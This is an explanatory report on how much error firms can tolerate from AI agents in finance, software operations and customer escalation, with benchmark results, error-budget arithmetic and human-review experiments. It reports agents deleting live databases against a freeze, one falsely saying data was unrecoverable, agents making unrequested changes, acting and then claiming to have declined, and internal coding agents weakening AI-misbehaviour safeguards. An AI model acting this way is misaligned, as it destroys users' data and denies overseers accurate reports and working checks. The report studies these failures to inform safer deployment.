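where v is the amount affected, p is the chance of an audit finding, and 1.75 stands for the amount itself plus a 75% penalty. With v at R$40,000 and p at 15%, a missed error costs R$10,500. An alarm about such an error is then worth investigating if it has more than a one in 42 chance of being right. Other fines don't depend on the amount at all. Errors in the presentation of a filing cost 0.5% of annual revenue, or R$50,000 for a company with revenue of R$10 million. These fines don't tell a firm what accuracy its agent needs, but they supply the loss per error for the break-even rule.

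In the initial study, a program with fixed rules lost an average of R$9,140 per company, while the two main agents lost R$12,331 and R$13,955. The agents could run the same rules as one of their tools, but in about 40% of attempts they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything. They also had access to a file with hints about the planted errors, so the comparison probably overstates their performance.

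A later study ran the rules automatically and let an agent add its own findings. Across 60 companies, the agent found nine more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. At R$250 per false alarm, the combination was slightly cheaper on average than the rules alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. The combination would be more expensive than the rules alone if a false alarm cost more than about R$581. The cheapest arrangement used the same AI model only to transcribe scanned pages and left the checking to the rules. It cost less than the combination for 54 of the companies and the same for the other six.

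Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because a validation check failed in the later study. The simulation also favors fixed rules because it was built from a known list of errors, while real books can contain mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. The results still support giving an agent the parts of the job that rules can't do, such as reading a poor scan. *FinBalance* (2026) supports the same division of work. The best of its six models produced an exactly correct balance sheet for 46% of records, and the models' balance sheets did not always follow from their own journal entries. Accounting software can add up those entries without error.

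False alarms also matter when an agent only flags invoices for a person to review. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes such a task with 60 invoices and gives separate credit for the share of bad invoices flagged, because missing one is the costly error. An agent that flagged every invoice would earn full credit on that measure but save the staff no work.

### Agents at work in finance

Tidalwave's SOLO, an agent already used for mortgage applications, falls far short of the accuracy that unreviewed lending would need. In the *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026), SOLO answered 84% of questions correctly, including 95% of yes-or-no questions but only 67% of those that asked for a list of accounts. The report describes it as suitable for real use, particularly with human oversight.

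A newer test version of SOLO scored 89% but tended to leave out transactions. A reviewer can miss these omissions because every entry on the list may be correct. If the missing entry is a regular loan repayment, the applicant will look better able to afford the mortgage. The reviewer would have to go back to the bank statements to find it, which would use up much of the time the agent saved.

Accountants also use AI for only part of their work. Murray (2025) describes research by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who found that accountants using generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. The AI took over some of the routine bookkeeping, and the accountants spent more time on clients and complicated cases.

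## IT and software operations: tolerated errors and measured performance

Operations teams, who keep websites and other software running, set numerical limits on errors long before AI agents existed. They usually set one limit for a whole service and use it to decide how freely anyone may change that service. If an agent changes live software, the errors it causes count toward the same limit as those caused by engineers.

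### Error budgets

A *service-level objective* is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service should work properly. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) defines the *error budget* as 1 minus that objective. A 99.9% objective leaves a budget of 0.1%, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days or, if the team counts requests instead, 1,000 failures per million.

Under Thurgood's policy, the team releases new versions as usual while the service meets its objective. If the service exceeds its budget over four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent fixes and security patches. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about eight minutes of complete outage, the team must investigate the cause.

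The policy restricts changes because they cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. Google Cloud (2018) also lists new releases among the top causes of outages at Google, though it treats freezing them as a last resort. Aiming for no outages would make almost any change too risky. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% reliability the wrong target for nearly everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions.

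An error budget has no effect unless the firm acts on it. Google's *Implementing SLOs* therefore lists a formal commitment to using the budget in decisions among the conditions for adopting it. For agents, that would mean suspending their permission to release changes when the budget runs out, as happens with engineers.

### How many bad changes fit in the budget

A firm can convert its budget into a tolerated rate of bad changes:

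f = B / (N × m × r),

where B is the number of minutes set aside for bad changes, N is the number of changes in the period, m is how many minutes a bad change lasts before somebody undoes it, and r is the share of users it affects. The invented examples below set aside 30 of the 43 minutes.

| Situation | Changes a month | Minutes until undone | Users affected | Tolerated rate of bad changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
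| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 100% | 3% |
| An agent triples the number of changes | 300 | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| Undoing a change takes an hour | 100 | 60 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Each change goes to a few users first | 100 | 10 | 5% | 60% |

An agent that makes three times as many changes must therefore be wrong a third as often, unless the firm also gets faster at *rollback* (restoring the previous version). Releasing each change to 5% of users first helps far more than any likely improvement in the agent. The error budget would still hold if 60% of changes failed, though no firm would want that failure rate.

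Deletions need a separate limit because the budget counts interruptions and can miss lost data. An online shop that has deleted last year's orders may still answer every request promptly and use none of its 43-minute budget.

Many teams also track their *change failure rate*, the share of releases that cause a failure in live use and need a fix or a rollback. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams about it. In DORA's 2024 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, the rate was 5% for the best of four groups, 20% for the second, 10% for the third and 40% for the worst. The second group ranked above the third despite its higher failure rate because DORA also ranked teams on speed, and the second group released more often.

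Even the best teams tolerate one failed release in 20. That rate is far higher than the one in 3,500 that the break-even rule gave for software changes that lose $500,000 when they fail. The two figures are compatible because most failed releases cost much less than $500,000 and teams can quickly undo them.

A team's change failure rate covers only the changes that passed its tests and human review. An agent's failure rate on a benchmark includes work that those checks would have stopped. To compare the two fairly, a firm would run the agent's changes through the same automatic tests and count the failures among those that pass.

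### One mistake on three systems

In a hypothetical case, an agent confuses a shop's live system with the test copy. The cost of the error depends on what the agent was about to do. The shop loses $1,000 for every minute the live system is down, and a review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors.

| Action on the wrong system | Result | Loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | A minute of useless reading | $1 | None: review never pays |
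| Restart a service | 30 seconds of interruption | $500 | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
| Delete a database table | Three hours to restore a backup | $180,000 | 0.007% (1 in 14,400) |

Better rollback raises these thresholds even if the agent stays the same. If the shop keeps a standby copy of the database and can switch to it in three minutes, the deletion costs $3,000 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 240.

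The number of systems an action affects matters just as much. When a service runs on 20 servers and the agent restarts one, the other 19 can usually take over its work without customers noticing. Restarting all 20 at once interrupts service for everyone. Even read-only actions carry some risk, since logs can contain passwords and an agent that misreads a log may then make the wrong repair.

What an agent can do depends more on its credential, the login through which it acts, than on its list of commands. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, argue that firms should therefore put their main controls on the credential. If a firm forbids one command, the agent can write a short script that does the same thing. On 12 tasks in their tests, an agent with a fixed set of tools used one tool to run its own code on the server and reach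 data that none of the tools covered. Removing an agent's delete tool therefore protects a database only if the agent's login also lacks permission to delete it.

### Ten versions of the same job

Bechard and colleagues work at ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their IT help desks. They tested agents on ten variants of each of 33 types of ServiceNow task, such as ordering equipment or recording a fault. The agents in the table below worked through a *terminal*, a window for typing commands, and sent requests directly to the platform.

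Their measure of consistency is the share of types for which all ten variants succeed. The variants of each type use the same operation with different records and details, whereas τ-bench's pass^k repeats an identical task. Their measure is closer to what an operations team needs to know, because the team will ask an agent to place many different orders rather than repeat one. But each variant is attempted only once, so the results don't show whether a failed order would have failed again.

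| Model | Single variant | All ten variants | All ten if variants were equally hard | Types with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 45.5% | 7.3% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% | 9.1% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% | 88% |

Sonnet 4.6 scored only about five points lower than Opus 4.6 on single variants, but it completed all ten variants of less than a quarter as many types. A team could not hand over work to Sonnet by type, because it completed some variants and failed others in nearly every type. Dividing work by type would be easier with GPT-5.4. It completed every variant of almost half the types and no variant of about 15%, which the team could leave to staff. These models date from early 2026, so current ones would probably score higher.

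The agents were most consistent at creating and ordering things. They completed all ten variants for 69% of the catalogue-order types and 55% of the types that involve filling in a form, but for none of the types that required reading or calculating a displayed value, such as a figure on a dashboard. Reading is therefore a poor task to hand over first if somebody will act on the number without checking it, even though it looks safe.

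Bechard and colleagues also found that terminal agents made or attempted unrequested changes in 9 of 465 runs (1.9%) where the task was only to look something up. At that rate, 10,000 lookups a day would include about 190 with such changes or attempts. In one task, the agent had to read the access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace it. A new token would cut off any program still using the old one.

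The usual grading can miss such errors. On 2 of 200 tasks that asked for a single new record, a terminal agent created two records, and one of those runs still passed because the grader only looked for a matching record. The audit covered the requests agents sent, not the final state of the platform, so it could have missed knock-on effects. Bechard and colleagues do not present their results as evidence that these agents are ready to run live systems unsupervised.

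Limiting an agent to narrow tools makes it less useful. With a ready-made set of 83 tools, Opus 4.6 completed only 16% of the ServiceNow tasks, largely because the set had no tool for about two thirds of them. With one general tool that could send any request to the platform, it completed 79.5%. A firm may therefore do better to give the agent a general tool and limit the permissions on its login.

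### OpenAI's agents on the company's own work

Figures from live technical work are rarer than benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish tasks for its researchers without human help. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, the estimates for August to mid-October were:

- 79% for watching training runs for problems
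- 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users

On this evidence, the agents do worst on serving code, where a bad change could affect every user. A false alarm about a training run takes up only a few minutes of a researcher's time. A missed alarm is more serious, because a faulty run can waste days of computing before anyone notices. The 79% figure does not separate the remaining cases into false alarms and missed alarms.

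OpenAI's percentages measure how often agents succeed without human intervention, not how often they make harmful changes. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the serving-code tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded once a researcher stepped in, and tests may have stopped much of the bad code before release. Still, a task that succeeds only with human help is a problem for an agent that would work without review.

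The agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. If they now delegate more of the work that agents do well, the figures partly reflect better choices by the researchers.

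The Rundown AI also describes how Anthropic's Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The earlier steps were easy to undo, so the engineer had to review only the deployment, which would affect the live system.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

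Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Until then, the freeze had existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the access needed to delete the data. The rollback kept the loss small, but Lemkin would have lost much more if he had believed the agent about what was recoverable.

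In 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, described a worse case. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a program called Terraform, which creates and removes cloud systems and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so the agent created duplicates of existing systems. While cleaning up, it loaded the old file, which listed the live site, and ran the command that destroys everything on the list.

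The command took down the site and deleted both the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. It would have been harmless if the file had listed only the duplicates. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a surviving copy of the database and restored it about a day later. A day's outage uses up 33 months of the error budget for a 99.9% availability target. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much, and he went back to running destructive commands himself.

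A change can be harmful without causing an outage or losing data. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An error budget would not count such a change, although it makes anything harmful the agents do afterwards less likely to be caught. A firm might therefore tolerate almost no unreviewed changes to its monitoring, even if it lets agents restart servers freely.

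These cases show how an agent's error can spread, but not how often it does, because nobody has published the number of database changes that agents made safely over the same period.

### How many firms allow unreviewed changes

Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that firms became more cautious in the summer of 2026. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said that their organisations let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automatic tests alone, or were building towards that within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In August, the share was 56%, with 32% already allowing it and 24% working on it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

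The two samples were different, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. August's sample had only 140 respondents, some from organisations that used no autonomous agents. It also included more people with the final say on buying AI, but that alone does not explain the fall, because the share among those buyers dropped too, from 88% to 61%. Still, the 19-point fall in one month may partly reflect who chose to answer. The 32% covers only specific low-risk agents or changes, so it does not show that a third of firms let agents alter their databases.

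Experience with testing may have contributed to the caution, though the surveys do not establish a cause. Among August respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers within the previous year. An organisation with one bad release in 500 counts the same as one with fifty, so this figure cannot provide a change failure rate. It does show that passing a firm's own tests is often not enough to keep faults from reaching customers.

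## How agents hand cases to people

A firm whose agent isn't reliable enough to handle every case alone can still let it handle some of them and send the rest to staff. This works only if the cases sent to staff include nearly all the ones the agent would get wrong, and if staff have time to deal with them.

### From trigger to decision

Every escalation starts with a trigger. A shop like the one in τ-bench might use five kinds:

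| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Orders paid for with two cards go to staff | Hard requests that no rule describes |
| Value limit | Staff handle refunds above $200 | Small refunds to the wrong person |
| Low confidence | The agent puts its chance of being right below 95% | Errors the agent makes confidently |
| Failed check | The card for the refund doesn't match the order | Errors that no check covers |
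| Customer request | The customer asks for a person | Customers who believe a wrong answer |

Value limits are easy to enforce because ordinary software can compare two numbers. Rules that look for particular wording are more fragile. A shop that escalates messages containing the word "fraud" will miss a customer who writes that somebody else has been using her card. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote lists of phrases to detect contradictions, missing information and danger signs in simulated healthcare cases. The lists caught every test phrase that used the expected wording but none of the 30 paraphrases. The researchers chose paraphrases that would avoid the lists, so the lists would probably do better on real messages.

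A check is most useful if it runs before the action, because a monitor that reads the conversation afterwards may find a problem only after the agent has, for example, issued a refund. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the instructions are incomplete, a verification is missing or the agent lacks authority. The checkpoint then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the case to a person.

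The employee who takes over needs to know what the customer wants, which records the agent consulted, why it stopped and what it has already changed. The list of changes should come from the log of tool calls, because the agent's own account can be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks where the correct response was to hold back. In 2.6% of these runs, the agent acted anyway and then told the user it had declined. An employee who believed this might issue a refund twice, or assume that a cancelled booking still existed. In another 17.8%, the agent did no harm but never told the user it had stopped, so nobody would know the case needed attention.

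The employee can then approve the agent's proposal, correct it, reject it or take over the case. If the firm records the decision and the reason, it also gains a test case with a known answer. Airbnb did something similar in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which 40 support staff chose between two AI-suggested replies, explained their choices and pointed out missing information in more than 5,000 cases. Airbnb used these records to retrain its models within weeks, instead of the three months its previous process took. The models' score for correct replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882, compared with 0.868 after retraining on records that staff had made outside live work. Staff also agreed with reviewers about missing information more often when they noted it during the conversation instead of afterwards.

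A test set built only from escalated cases would leave out the errors that no trigger caught, so the firm should add a random sample of the cases the agent kept. It should also state which test cases ought to end in a handover. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes a phone customer with a PIN-locked SIM card that the agent could not unlock. The agent correctly transferred the customer, but AI graders counted the transfer as a success in one run and a failure in another. Training an agent on such grades could teach it to keep cases it should hand over.

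### Selective automation

In *selective automation*, the agent keeps cases where its confidence is above a threshold and escalates the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases it keeps, and the *error rate among kept cases* is the share of those it gets wrong. A higher threshold reduces coverage, but it also reduces the error rate if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Suppose an agent would fail 150 of 1,000 cases if it handled them all. With a threshold in place, it escalates 250 cases, including 120 of those failures:

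| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| Kept | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 75%, and the error rate among kept cases is 30/750, or 4%. The threshold caught 80% of the failures, but more than half of the handovers were unnecessary. If the firm tolerates errors in 1% of kept cases, the agent can miss only 7 failures instead of 30, so it must escalate 143 of the 150 failures.

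A stricter threshold may not achieve this. If the 30 remaining failures are scattered at random among the 750 cases the agent keeps, escalating another 250 cases would catch about 10 of them and leave 20 in 500, which is still 4%. The firm would have doubled its staff's work without making the remaining automation any safer, and it would still need a better way to recognise failures.

At ten minutes per case, 250 escalations take about 42 hours, roughly a working week for one person. A firm with 10,000 requests a day would need about 52 people working eight hours each. Staff also make mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate the success rate of the agent and staff together as

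R = ca + (1 − c)h,

where c is coverage, a is the agent's success rate on the cases it keeps, and h is the staff's success rate on escalated cases. If staff get 90% of these right, R is 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.90, or 94.5%. The 55 errors consist of 30 by the agent and 25 by staff. To hold all errors to 1% of the 1,000 cases with an agent that misses 7, staff could make only three mistakes in 250 cases. Escalated cases may also be harder than average, so the firm should measure h on those cases instead of relying on its staff's usual error rate.

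### Ranking cases by confidence

Selective automation depends more on discrimination, the ability to rank likely successes above likely failures, than on calibration, the accuracy of the stated percentages. An agent that gets 85% of cases right and reports 85% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its failures from its successes. If it instead reported 99% when it was right and 97% when it was wrong, it would be badly overconfident about its failures, but a threshold of 98% would send every failure and no successes to staff.

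Developers often correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores, such as by lowering all the high ones. This usually leaves the cases in the same order, so an agent that keeps the top 750 still keeps the same 750. The 4% error rate in the example comes from imperfect ranking, because an agent with 85% accuracy and a perfect ranking could keep 850 of 1,000 cases without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that this kind of rescaling does little to improve selection, and that methods that can change the order, such as combining several models, help more. They tested image and text classifiers, so the size of the gain may differ for agents.

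Calibration still matters when some errors cost more than others, because a firm that ranks cases by expected loss needs the agent's confidence percentages themselves to be accurate.

Chatrath and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, measured how ranking affects staff workload. They tested 16 agents on 750 audits of hospital records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Agents stated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of escalated cases right. They looked for the least review that would reliably bring overall accuracy to 76%. The discrimination score below is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

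| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | Discrimination | Cases sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needs a quarter fewer reviews because its confidence separates right from wrong answers better. A model whose confidence ranks answers well may still lack a usable threshold close to the target. Qwen had none, so it had to escalate far more cases than the target required. Gemini used only five confidence levels, and none of them worked as a threshold, so all its cases would need review.

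None of these agents comes close to the error rates a firm might tolerate for refunds or payments. By the formula above, Sonnet 5 was still wrong on about 16% of the cases it kept. When Chatrath and colleagues raised the target to 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of cases to clinicians. The results also depend on the assumption that clinicians would be 90% accurate on the escalated audits, which nobody measured.

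### Letting the agent choose its own threshold

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the break-even rule as a confidence threshold, assuming the reviewer catches every error. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 95% likely to be right.

Models that choose for themselves when to escalate can be far from this threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each came with a hint and the hint's accuracy. The model predicted the decision, then either acted on its prediction or escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the hint was about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91% accurate. Two models had fitted thresholds above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the hint was almost certainly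 right. A firm that replaced one model with another from the same family could therefore see its staff's workload jump, or its errors rise, without changing any rule.

Instructions helped some models. When the prompt said that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-mini was allowed to reason for longer, its share of cost-minimising choices rose from 65% to 87%. Training a small Qwen model to work through the costs raised its share to almost 100%. But that fell to about 84% when the prompt no longer stated the model's accuracy, because the model then made up a figure. So a model can learn to calculate when to escalate and still lack a good estimate of its own accuracy. If the firm has such an estimate from its own tests, ordinary software can apply the threshold.

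### Handover in deployed systems

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how organisations were using agents between April and November 2025. The researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom described agents in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge the output.

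These figures show close human involvement, but they don't measure how often a person checked an action before it took effect. An intervention may just be the user's next instruction, and human evaluation includes testing during development. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks.

The interviews describe several arrangements that don't require the agent to recognise its own mistakes. One agent that investigates faults in live software can write reports for engineers but can't change the system. Other agents make changes in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, and the changes must pass automatic checks before they go live. Some agents that serve outside customers follow a fixed sequence of actions and need a person's approval at critical steps.

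Teams that used a second model to grade outputs also had people check some of them. The grading model gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest. One of these systems helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. Random sampling can reveal errors in responses that scored high. If experts checked 75 of the 750 kept cases in the worked example, they would find about three of the 30 failures. The other 27 would still get through, but the firm would learn that its threshold was letting too many through.

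Escalation also suited these systems because most did not need to respond quickly. Two thirds of those who answered the survey question about response times could accept minutes or more, and 15 of the 20 systems in the interviews could work in the background. A customer waiting in a live chat would notice the delay from a handover much more.

### Tests of whether agents stop when they should

Agents left to decide when to stop often carry on. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks based on industrial quality control, using simulated data. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a common method for improving factory processes. The agent has to check whether each stage supports the next. For example, if a gauge is too imprecise, an analysis of its measurements is invalid. The test includes versions of 40 decision points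 where the check passes and versions where it fails, so an agent can't do well by always continuing or always stopping.

The models chose the right route 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed. In 272 decisions after a failed check, the agent had reported the check's result correctly, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them, so misreading the data doesn't explain most of the gap.

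The scoring is strict: an agent that runs a forbidden calculation fails even if it leaves the result out of its report. Experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the models and estimated that the agent had acted on invalid evidence after a failed check in 47% of them. That rate is still far too high for unreviewed work. The test covers whether agents stop and change course, not whether they hand a case to a person, but an agent that carries on after a failed check isn't handing over the case at that point.

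Telling agents that they were allowed to stop had mixed effects. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% after failed checks but fell from 82% to 67% after passed checks. Across the test's 52 failed and 248 passed checks, Astra made about 29 more correct decisions after failed checks and 37 fewer after passed ones. The instruction is worth using with Astra if wrongly continuing does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a mistake after a passed check. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy after failed checks rose from 17% to 44% without such a drop after passed checks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy barely changed. A firm would have to test the instruction on its own agent.

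*AgentAbstain* covers more everyday work. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a broken tool, so that the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven of the 17 models tested cancelled the flight before pointing out the problem. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they should act and 59% when they should hold back. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. These models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

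These results suggest that relying on an agent's own caution is risky. The models were no more likely to hold back when an action would change records than when the task only asked for information. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had already seen that reason. Software that blocks the refund after a failed check would be safer than an instruction telling the agent to notice the failure.

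Agents also fail to ask for information they lack. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five essential details from each, or made them unclear. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only relevant questions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found out 61% of these details, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex found out only 14%, though a similar share of its questions were relevant.

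Sorting requests when they arrive would not solve this. When Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, it found only 11% of the missing details. Most of the reasons to ask appeared only after work had begun, so an agent would still need a way to hand over a case partway through.

### Missed and unneeded handovers

Reducing missed handovers usually produces more unneeded ones. Zheng and colleagues tested five small models, with up to 9.7 billion parameters, on 320 simulated healthcare cases, 100 of which required a person. The models missed between 32% and 97% of the required handovers. Setting a threshold on the models' stated confidence didn't help any of them. Rules based on the wording of the case cut the strongest model's missed handovers from 32 to 24 but raised its unneeded ones from 4 to 16. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a missed handover does more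 than 1.5 times as much harm as an unneeded one, which is almost certainly true in healthcare. However, these counts depend on the judgment of one of the researchers, not a clinician, about which cases required a person.

Besides wasting time, an unneeded handover can cause a task to fail. *HAS-Bench* (2026) examined 13 tasks that agents completed under one arrangement but failed when people had more control. An AI judge attributed seven of the failures to people stepping in too early and six to redundant or distracting input. The audit covered only tasks that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

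Agents with a narrower job can do much better. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers in a regulated business and routes them to the right help. More than 90% of its handovers were necessary, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have. If 100 of 1,000 customers needed a person, the agent would miss fewer than 10 and transfer about 10 others unnecessarily. Routing a customer is probably easier than noticing one's own errors, so this result may not apply to an agent that also issues refunds.

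### A temporary bridge or a lasting design

Some people see escalation as a temporary step toward full automation, because an agent that stops making mistakes no longer needs anyone to catch them. Pan and colleagues suggest that it may last, since the teams they studied had deliberately built people into their systems. Those teams' choices are weak evidence of what firms will want once agents and tests improve, because the teams were using 2025 models and relied on people partly for lack of good automatic tests.

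Arithmetic supports the bridge view for escalations based on low confidence. Suppose the agent in the worked example improves until it would fail only 15 of 1,000 cases, while its threshold still catches 80% of failures and flags the same share of good cases as before. It would then escalate 12 failures and about 151 cases it would have handled correctly. Staff would see roughly 13 good cases for every bad one, and the firm would have reason to loosen the threshold or drop it.

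This depends on agents continuing to improve at the cases they handle themselves, but better agents do not automatically get better at holding back. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask for help, which improved both its questions and its results. Developers can therefore teach this skill, but they have to do so deliberately.

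Other triggers have little to do with the agent's ability. A more capable agent still can't unlock a SIM card without the necessary access, or know a preference that the customer hasn't mentioned. A firm may want a person to authorise very large payments however rarely the agent is wrong, and EU rules on online financial services give some customers the right to ask for a person. As agents improve, firms are likely to need fewer people to catch mistakes, but they will still need some to supply information, authorise actions and deal with customers who want a person. Those cases will probably take longer than a routine refund, so the number of staff a firm needs may fall more slowly than the number of handovers.

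## How well people catch an agent's errors, and when they trust it

Handing a case to a person prevents an error only if that person notices it. Reviewers have their own reliability, and a firm can measure it just as it measures the agent's. If the agent gets a share q of its actions wrong and reviewers catch a share d of those, the share of actions that are still wrong after review is

q(1 − d).

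If q is 2%, 200 of every 10,000 actions are wrong. A catch rate of 90% leaves 20 of those errors in place, or 0.2% of actions. A catch rate of 13.6% leaves 173, or about 1.7%, so the firm has paid for 10,000 checks and stopped 27 errors. The 13.6% figure comes from a 2026 experiment with more than a thousand testers.

### Approving commands one at a time

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company began in August to replace these prompts with an automated check. A second model now blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems outside the user's own.

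To compare human review with an automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout.

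Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. If q is 2%, the check alone would leave 0.22% of actions wrong, and having a person review every action the check allows would lower that only to 0.21%. The second figure assumes that people would be as attentive with the check as without it, but they might well be less attentive.

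In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in a hundred were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since people often reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but they suggest that people use their judgement more when they can see the agent's whole plan. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

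Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harm. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested.

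This second comparison is weaker evidence, because Anthropic didn't assign users to one mode or the other. Some people may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session differently, that alone could produce a gap.

The experiment has limits too. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it work longer without interruption. The testers probably took less care than they would at work, because a bad command in the test environment could not hurt their own code, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the check blocked by mistake. Still, to match the check, developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous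 commands as the testers did.

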